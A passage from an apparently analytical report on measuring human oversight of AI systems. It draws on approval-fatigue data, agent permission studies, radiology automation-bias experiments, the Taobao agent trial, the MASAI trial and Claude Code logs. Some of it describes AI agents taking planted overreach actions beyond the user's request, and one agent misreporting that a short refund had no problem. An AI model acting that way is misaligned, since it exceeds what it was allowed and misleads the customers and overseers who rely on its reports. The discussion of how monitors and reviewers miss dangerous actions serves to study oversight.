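The testers did worse as sessions went on. Anthropic reports that they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports the same decline among software practitioners, who said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

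Tiredness is only one possible cause. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has also learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, which is a reason to check less, as in Lijo's model. A break would help a tired reviewer but wouldn't change what she expects. Differences between people could contribute too. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between testers who saw it early and other testers who saw it late. If the vendor didn't choose at random when each tester saw the command, the late group might contain more people who approve things quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the timing or how many testers were in the late group. If there were 100, a rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%.

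If the number of prompts does cause the decline, showing people fewer of them could stop more dangerous commands. Suppose a routing rule sends a user so few prompts that she keeps blocking 17% of the dangerous ones she sees instead of 5%. A recall of only about 30% would then be enough to do better than showing her everything, because 17% of 30% is just over 5%. Her correction burden would fall while oversight improved, although at that recall about 95% of the dangerous commands would still go through unless something else stopped them.

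### Fewer prompts for everyday users

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who supervised an AI agent under different permission systems. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each oversaw the same simulated day, in which the agent handled email, an airport trip and some purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were planted "overreach", actions that went beyond anything the user had asked for. One of these was reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

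One group had to approve or deny every action. In a second group, an AI model had already decided which actions to let through and which to send to the user. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | User decides everything | AI routes actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
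| Overreach actions shown to users | 238 of 238 | 308 of 308 | 199 of 245 |
| Approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The AI model sent 10 of the 18 actions to users, including all 7 overreach actions. Its routing recall on this script was 100% and its precision was 70%, far better than any system achieved on the hospital audits. Users nevertheless approved 142 of the 308 overreach actions it sent them, so almost half of the planted errors went ahead. Routing accuracy does not measure this kind of failure.

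Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people visibly more careful. This doesn't contradict the Claude Code result, because even an 18-prompt session is short compared with one of 50.

The group with standing rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the overreach back to them as prompts, and they then approved two-thirds of it. That approval rate is high partly because people who firmly objected to something could write a "never" rule, and the system then blocked it without asking them. After adjustment, blocking was still 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided everything, with an interval from 8 to 32 points. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants reported high levels of control under all three systems, so users' confidence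 in their oversight is weak evidence that it works.

The detection rate also depended heavily on which errors Yan had planted. When users decided everything, 30 of 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 of 34 approved a public post saying that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call would raise the share of overreach blocked in that group from 60% to 68%. Many people would probably welcome the call even though they hadn't asked for it. Before an organisation counts an approval as a missed error, it needs to be sure reviewers would agree the output was wrong.

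### Evidence on the screen

The commands in the Claude Code test were visibly dangerous. In other cases, the prompt doesn't contain the evidence a reviewer would need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

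Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers were assigned to each of four designs for the approval screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with a short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
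| User's instruction and a full log of earlier steps added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, reorganised around the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

People with the ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Telling them to concentrate harder might not have helped much, because the screen didn't show the user's instruction or the file's history.

People also became readier to refuse as the screens improved, since they turned down more safe requests too. Signal detection theory can separate this effect from improvement in telling safe and unsafe requests apart, if we treat each group as a single reviewer. Sensitivity, which measures the ability to tell them apart, rises from 1.26 with the ordinary prompt to 1.77 with the last screen. If people with the ordinary prompt had become as ready to refuse as those with the last screen, with no change in sensitivity,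 they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe requests. So roughly 12 points of the 31-point improvement come from readiness to refuse, and the rest come from greater sensitivity.

Better detection took more time. At the median speeds, 100 decisions take 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 55 minutes with the last screen. An organisation trying to minimise correction burden would choose the prompt with which people missed the most errors.

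Most of the gain came from adding facts, and the effect of reorganising them is less certain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the last screen than with the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

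Medical researchers use similar experiments to study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

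| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions presumably helped people, so these drops reflect both losing that help and being misled by wrong suggestions. Even so, the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

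When the AI's suggestions are right, the three groups' accuracy differs by less than three percentage points. Suppose a hospital's AI were right 95% of the time. At these rates, inexperienced readers would get 77% of all cases right and very experienced ones 80%, so the hospital might conclude that either group could supervise the AI. It would see the difference between 20% and 46% only if it looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, and planted errors supply enough of those cases.

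In a 2025 follow-up, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues used real mistakes made by commercial software. They selected 20 brain scans on which the software had marked possible aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm. Nine radiologists read every scan twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

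Where the software raised a false alarm, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without its help, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see its marks. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans in these cases 21 times instead of 9. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 certain ratings to 14, which could be chance, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With three people in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by software errors, especially since the very experienced readers in the mammography study were affected.

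With the software, average reading times fell by 28% for the least experienced group, 19% for the middle group and 23% for the most experienced. A log of reading times would therefore show a similar benefit for readers whom the false alarms misled and for those who dismissed them. The inexperienced readers also found every aneurysm with the software, but only 69% without it. An organisation that counted only planted false alarms would miss that benefit.

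Kim and colleagues selected scans with false alarms, not scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. A missed aneurysm may be harder for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a study in which readers typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at those cancers.

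Experience helped again in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists. Misleading AI output almost halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers, while accuracy held steady among trainees who had completed a breast-imaging rotation. But even when the AI was right, the early-stage trainees chose the correct BI-RADS rating for only 44% of cancers. Some of what looks like deference to the AI may therefore be a lack of skill, which warnings not to trust the AI won't fix.

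Doctors who edit AI-drafted text also have trouble noticing what is missing. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But simulation studies in the same review still found consequential errors after editing, and the review suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot. A missing allergy, unlike a wrong drug dose, leaves nothing in the draft to notice. Doctors in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, but that figure doesn't show whether they looked for omissions.

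### Planted threats at airports

Airport security uses planted errors in its daily work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, so nobody searches the bag for it. If she lets the bag through, the system shows her what she missed. Over time, the airport can use the results to calculate a detection rate for each screener and each kind of threat.

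An insurer could do much the same with claims its AI decides. It would copy old claims that the AI got wrong, and some that it got right, and change the identifying details. It would then add the copies to reviewers' queues with the AI's original answers and explanations. The software would record each reviewer's decision and remove the copies before the insurer paid anything on them.

Small effects would take a long time to detect. If the insurer planted errors in 2% of its reviews, and people reviewed 200 of every 1,000 claims, it would collect about four results per 1,000 claims. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, it would need roughly 80 results from before the change and 80 from after, or about 20,000 claims in each period. A large insurer could manage this for its review team as a whole but probably not for each reviewer.

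The method used to measure detection rates in airport baggage screening can also be used for the review of AI outputs, but good rates in screening are no reason to expect good rates in AI review. Bag screeners examine an image without being told whether the bag is safe, while a claims reviewer sees the answer the AI has already given, often with a plausible explanation.

### Too easy, too frequent or too recognisable

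Invented errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two sets also contained different kinds of danger, so the gap may not be entirely due to one set being synthetic.

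Even the real cases may have been too easy. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they excluded dangers that nobody noticed. The insurer's old claims would have the same gap if they included only errors that reviewers had caught. Random audits are a better source of errors.

Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the Claude Code classifier with two sets of synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate across the two sets fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find weaknesses and that neither figure describes ordinary use.

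Planted errors that are too easy can make oversight look better than it is, but they rarely make it look worse. Reviewers who catch 95% of easy planted errors may still miss many subtle ones. If reviewers catch only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, however, the ease of the test is unlikely to have understated how well they catch real dangers.

The frequency of errors causes a similar bias. In the main part of the mammography study, 30% of outputs were wrong, compared with 39% in Yan's simulated day and 50% in the study of approval screens. People who meet that many errors may catch more of them, as the blood-cell labellers did in the earlier field experiment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image abnormal when a list contains unusually many cancers. These studies may therefore overstate the share of errors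 reviewers would catch when the AI is nearly always right.

Routing also changes how often reviewers see errors. In the example of 1,000 claims, 10% of all the AI's decisions were wrong, but 35% of those that reached reviewers were. If the insurer planted errors among cases drawn from all claims, it would test its reviewers under conditions they never work in. Planted errors should go into the reviewers' own queue and should raise its error rate only slightly.

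Reviewers may also recognise planted errors, for example because an invented claim mentions a garage that doesn't exist or because the same case appears twice. The detection rate then measures how well they spot tests. In the Claude Code experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, even though it had nothing to do with the task and could have looked out of place. In routine use, the risk grows as reviewers see more planted cases and discuss them, so an organisation would need a steady supply of new ones. It can also compare the detection rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors that a blind audit finds in the same queue. A much higher rate for planted errors would suggest that they are too easy or too familiar.

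## Randomised trials in working services

In a randomised trial in a working service, researchers randomly assign real customers or patients to the service with AI or the ordinary one, then compare what happens to the two groups. Tests with planted errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but nobody's refund or diagnosis depends on the planted cases.

This comparison covers everyone in the service, including people whose cases no reviewer opened. It also accounts for the mistakes people make without AI. The insurer in the earlier example could learn from a random audit that 4.4% of its claims end up wrong, but not whether claims handlers working alone would do better. But a trial tests a whole arrangement at once, so researchers can rarely tell which part helped or did harm.

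Two large trials, one in online customer service and one in breast cancer screening, recorded workload, routing and outcomes together.

### An AI agent in Taobao's customer service

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main shopping site. The agent could run a customer-service chat by itself, from working out the problem to applying the standard remedy. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One of the five authors works at Alibaba.

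The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, all the workers handled their chats by hand. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers had the AI agent, while the other 345 continued by hand. The agent took only chats about standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. Workers with the agent supervised these chats, could take one over at any time, and still handled their other chats themselves.

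To estimate the agent's effect, Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed between the two periods:

$$Y_{it} = \beta\,T_{it} + \theta_i + \mu_t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

$Y_{it}$ is worker $i$'s average result on day $t$, and $T_{it}$ is 1 if the worker had the agent that day and 0 otherwise. $\theta_i$ accounts for lasting differences between workers and $\mu_t$ for differences between days, so $\beta$ is the effect of the agent.

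| Effect of having the agent | All chats | Chats that qualified for the AI | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −3% | −15% | −2% |
| Customer came back within 7 days about the same problem | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +2.3 points (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.41 | +0.09 |

A manager who looked only at the averages for all chats would see slightly faster service but miss the fall in ratings, which shows up only in the middle column because so few chats qualified for the AI.

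Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers came back, but that conclusion is shaky for the chats that qualified for the AI. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 points fewer repeat contacts to 5.2 points more. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

### How the supervised chats ended

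Two programs monitored each of the agent's chats. One checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do. Either could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a customer who had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker then took over, found that the customer hadn't claimed back a service fee, and refunded the rest. If the customer had accepted the agent's answer, the chat would have counted as needing no correction.

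The next table covers 11,069 supervised chats and compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over for technical reasons | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Handed over because of frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
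| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and quote the coefficients as percentages, for example a fall of 64.6% for the last group. The table converts them into actual changes.)

Random assignment doesn't protect these comparisons, because it determined only which workers had the agent, not which chats ran into trouble. Wang and colleagues therefore paired supervised chats with chats from the control group, matching them on the type of problem, the worker's past performance, the customer's history, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. They found matches for 11,069 of the 11,507 supervised chats.

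The matching used information about the chat only from its beginning, which matters most for the frustrated customers. Everyone in that group became frustrated, but their matches had only started in a similar mood, and many presumably stayed calm. Some of the 0.93-point gap therefore comes from selecting unhappy customers and would exist even if the agent and the worker had done nothing wrong.

Customers rated only 17% of all chats, although the share was similar for workers with and without the agent.

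### Correct handovers that came too late

The frustration monitor sent unhappy customers to a person, which counts as success under routing recall, but those customers fared worst on both quality measures. On average, 57% of the message exchanges in these chats had already taken place when the worker took over, compared with 35% in the technical handovers and 40% when workers stepped in on their own initiative.

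Workers also seem to have put less into these chats:

| After the handover | Technical reasons | Frustration | Worker stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

A language model classified whether workers took the initiative, and its labels matched those of trained human raters in 95% of a sample of 500. Workers' empathy scores hardly differed between the groups. The difference in reply times between the first two columns could easily be due to chance.

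Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think they can no longer save a chat. That is plausible, but the difference is only about one message in ten, and workers also have less opportunity to write when an angry customer leaves early. Session logs can't separate the two explanations.

Frustrated customers needed the least human work of the three groups, measured in messages per handover, but their handovers went worst. An organisation that tracks correction burden this way could mistake these handovers for easy cases.

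Pay may have contributed. Taobao's workers are freelancers paid per chat, and for most chats a quality bonus multiplies that pay. For chats that qualified for the AI, pay depended only on the number of chats, whether the agent or a person handled them, so workers had no financial reason to watch the agent closely or spend extra time calming an angry customer. Pay alone can't explain why frustrated customers got less effort than customers with technical problems, since both kinds of chat paid the same.

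The pay rule might also help explain why workers with the agent earned slightly higher ratings on chats the agent never touched, and switched away from those chats less often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent reducing the workers' load, but these were also the chats in which quality still earned a bonus.

Earlier intervention was associated with better outcomes. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell by 0.52 points instead of 0.93, and repeat contacts may have decreased. However, workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked the ones they expected to rescue. A trial that randomly varied how soon the monitor handed over a chat would show whether intervening earlier improves outcomes.

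Customers show frustration only after something has gone wrong, so it is a late signal. A monitor could react to earlier signs, such as a customer asking the same question twice. It would then hand over more chats that the agent could have finished, which would lower routing precision and coverage but might serve customers better.

### Chats that stayed with the agent

The chats that the agent finished alone lost 0.86 rating points, almost as much as the chats with frustrated customers. They would still look ideal in a workload report, because they took about half as long as their matches and needed no human messages.

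The chats that stayed with the agent were four times as numerous, so they lowered the average more. Weighting each group's loss by its share of chats gives a total loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. The chats that stayed with the agent account for about two-thirds of that total, and the frustrated customers for less than a fifth. Better handovers would therefore not have prevented most of the loss.

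Selection is less of a worry here than with the frustrated customers. These were chats in which neither monitor raised an alarm and no worker saw a need to step in, so they were probably easier than average. That should have raised their ratings compared with their matches, yet the ratings were much lower. (It probably also exaggerates the time saved, since easy chats tend to be short.)

Repeat contacts didn't rise in this group, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, not to unsolved problems. But customers who gave up with their problems unsolved would also leave low ratings and not come back.

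A large share of these chats were probably missed exceptions if a case needs a person whenever a person would have served the customer better, but many may not have been if it needs one only when the AI gets it wrong. Alibaba's monitors checked for frustration and for requests beyond the agent's abilities, so they would not have flagged a customer who was quietly dissatisfied.

The agent dates from 2024, and a newer one might communicate better. Alibaba gave the 2024 agent to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the experiment ended, so there was no comparison group from then on.

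### One radiologist or two

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could select the scans that need a second reader. When its final results appeared, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

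The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, the AI system Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the scan without them. For the other women, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

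A radiologist looked at every scan in both groups, so in this report's terms coverage was zero. The AI determined only how much human attention a scan got.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened over the following two years. The counts in the last row come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

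| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Only 3,800 scans (7.2%) scored 10, so most women's scans got one reading instead of two. The totals also include readings at meetings where two radiologists settle doubtful cases together, and the number of those meetings barely changed.

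Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not time the readings in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, and at that speed the trial saved about 970 hours in total. A radiologist who reads alone and then checks the AI's marks may take longer, but each of these readings would have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving.

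Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (95% interval 9% to 51%). They also called back 8% more women, though this difference could be due to chance, and almost none of the increase came from false alarms.

The radiologists often overrode the AI's flags. Scans in about the top 1% of risk carried a special flag, with an instruction to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists called back only 39% of these women. The experiments with wrong suggestions might lead one to expect worse judgement, although wrong suggestions were far more common in those experiments.

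The design relied on the AI influencing the radiologists. Lång and colleagues wanted low scores to make them less willing to call a woman back and high scores to make them more willing, which amounts to moving the cutoff in signal detection theory. The danger is that a radiologist may be less careful with a low-scoring scan that contains a cancer. The number of readings and the number of women called back would not show whether this had happened.

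### Cancers between screenings as a check

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Typically, a woman notices a lump and sees a doctor. Her diagnosis doesn't depend on the AI's score or a radiologist's reading of the earlier scan, so interval cancers can reveal errors that everyone in the screening service missed. They provide a kind of audit of every case, whether one or two radiologists read the scan.

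Interval cancers were therefore the trial's main outcome. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in return for the lower workload. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just below the 20% limit, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts but implies more certainty than the trial provides.

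Leaving out interval cancers makes the routing look more accurate than it was. Among the first 39,996 women screened with AI, radiologists found 244 cancers, 208 of them in scans with a score of 10. Routing recall was therefore 85%, assuming that only scans with cancer needed a second reader. This figure excludes every cancer the radiologists missed, and they were probably more likely to miss one when only one of them read the scan.

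Norwegian data allow a rough estimate of the size of the error. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI and found that 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10, compared with only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the 82 interval cancers in MASAI followed the same pattern, 45 of them were in scans that went to a single radiologist, and routing recall across the whole trial was about 77%.

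A second radiologist wouldn't have found all 45, because some interval cancers develop after the scan and others don't show on a mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers were clearly suspicious on the previous scan. Radiologists have to review the earlier scans to find out which errors were avoidable. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) reports such a review for 429 women, in which two radiologists sorted the earlier scans into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the cancer was visible.

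Chance should have spread the unavoidable cancers evenly between the trial's groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but they do make it less sensitive to avoidable misses. Suppose a quarter of the control group's 93 interval cancers, about 23, had been clearly visible. The trial can't rule out an 18% increase in all interval cancers, or about 17 more cases. If all 17 were visible cancers that radiologists overlooked, such misses would have risen by almost three-quarters. The trial's best estimate is that interval cancers fell, but it gives weaker reassurance about avoidable misses than about interval cancers overall.

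Interval cancer counts also cover only the two years after screening. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Because the groups were randomised, they should have started with roughly the same number of cancers, so many of the extra 76 were probably slow-growing tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early tumour, which is mildly reassuring. The next screening round should be more informative, because the control group should have more cancers left to find.

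The same time limit affects sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects. Gommers and colleagues report 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Both figures count only cancers found within the follow-up period. If the control group actually had 420 cancers, the number found in the AI group, its radiologists detected only 62% of them.

MASAI took place at one centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of scanner and one version of the AI. It can't show whether the additional cancers came from the risk scores, the marks on the images or how the AI divided up the readings. Other ways of using AI have had smaller effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by 4%, and a Korean one in which AI supported a single radiologist and detection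 rose by about 14%. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the studies addressed different questions.

### Outcomes beside workload and routing counts

In both trials, the AI reduced human work where it was used. Most of the Swedish scans in the AI group got one reading instead of two, and Taobao's agent finished about a third of its chats alone, although it took on only a small part of all chats. These workload measures alone would not show that the outcomes differed. Swedish women with AI-supported screening had more cancers found and no clear increase in the number missed, while Taobao's customers were less satisfied with the chats the agent took on.

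The outcomes were informative because they didn't depend on a reviewer noticing an error. A tumour grows whether or not a radiologist saw it, and a customer can give a low rating to a chat that no worker opened. The ratings are a weaker measure, however, because five out of six Taobao customers gave none, whereas Sweden's cancer registry records nearly every diagnosis. Ratings also reflect the tone of the conversation as well as its result, and a repeat contact within a week captures only the problems that customers still care enough to pursue.

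Speed is the main advantage of the weaker measures. Taobao had ratings the same day and repeat contacts after a week, early enough to change the monitor during the experiment. MASAI's researchers had to wait more than two years for their main outcome, so as an interim safeguard they checked the number of cancers found after 80,000 women had taken part. Detection with AI was 6.1 per 1,000, and they could have stopped the trial if it had fallen to 3 per 1,000.

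An insurer could run a similar trial by randomly sending some claims through the AI with human review and others to claims handlers working alone, then counting the payments found to be wrong over the following year. If every wrong payment were found, the trial would need about 6,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 4.4% to 5.5%. If only a quarter were found, it would need about 25,000 in each group.

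## Logs from systems in use

An insurer would wait at least a year for the results of such a trial. Meanwhile, its software records every approval, correction and handover at almost no extra cost. Logs like these cover far more cases than most experiments and show how people behave in their own work rather than on tasks chosen by a researcher. But they seldom record whether a decision was right, so a claim approved by mistake usually looks the same as one approved correctly.

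### How people supervise Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported how people use Claude Code, the coding agent from the experiment with dangerous commands. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. They could also interrupt it at any time.

| Measure | Change | Counted per | People compared |
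|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | about 20% to over 40% | session | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with about 750 |
| Interruptions by the user | about 5% to 9% | turn | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Human interventions | 5.4 to 3.3 | session | Anthropic's own staff, August and December 2025 |
| Success rate | doubled | session in the hardest category | Anthropic's own staff, August and December 2025 |

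A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns and that each user prompt leads to around 10 actions. At that rate, new users interrupt about once in five sessions, or once in 200 actions, and experienced users about once in three sessions, or once in 110 actions. The share of turns interrupted is nearly twice as high for experienced users, or four percentage points higher. The Decoder emphasized the small absolute difference, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

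The staff's 5.4 interventions per session probably include more than interruptions, such as answers to Claude's questions or new instructions. At the rates in the table, a four-turn session would contain only 0.2 to 0.4 interruptions, so interruptions alone could account for the staff's count only if their sessions were many times longer than usual. A broader count would explain how interventions could fall among staff while interruptions rose with experience among users in general.

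The fall in interventions per session also depends on what counts as a session. Ten interventions average 5 per session over two sessions but 3.3 over three, so the figure would have fallen if staff had started new sessions more often, even if Claude needed just as much help. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions appear to cover all tasks, so the two figures may be based on different tasks.

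Experienced users may also have been unlike other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Someone who relies on a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it in the first week. Anthropic adds that some of the rise in auto-approval could come from users changing a default setting that never suited them.

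Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or making a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

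### Success as the transcript shows it

The drop in staff interventions alone could mean that people supervised less carefully, but the success rate also doubled, which suggests that the AI improved. However, Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and a transcript could look like a success if a person accepted faulty code and moved on.

According to the later study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic doesn't observe what happens to users' work afterwards. The study's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Among sessions in which the user showed at least intermediate knowledge of the task, Claude judged 91 to 92% at least partly successful. Only 28 to 33% of these sessions reached "verified success", which requires Claude to judge the session a success and find at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

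Even the rate of verified success depends partly on the overseer. Managers had the highest rate of any large occupation in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests they may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. A user who confirms bad work without checking it would also raise the rate.

The study also gives a reason not to count every correction as a burden. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. In comparisons of similar work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, about half the rate of more knowledgeable users. Some of this link between expertise and success may come from the method, because Claude rated both from the same transcript. Still, an organisation that rewarded people for making fewer corrections might penalise its best supervisors.

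### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The company concluded that many users were clicking through the prompts by reflex.

The 97% doesn't establish inattention, because a low rejection rate can also mean that few of the commands were bad. The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands is much stronger evidence.

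The comparison with plans shows that people will object when Claude gives them something they can judge. Claude presents a plan in ordinary language before the work begins, and the plan often involves choices the user has an opinion about. Users may reject a plan because they want the work done another way, not because the plan is wrong. The two rejection rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't measure lost attention.

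Standing permissions also complicate the 97%, because actions that run without a prompt don't count towards it. People who still see many prompts therefore have the most influence on the figure. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and most of these users had rules broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

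Such rules can also change the rejection rate by themselves. Suppose a user rejects 3 of every 100 prompts, then writes a rule that automatically allows 80 of the harmless commands. She now rejects 3 of the remaining 20 prompts, or 15%, although she is no more careful than before.

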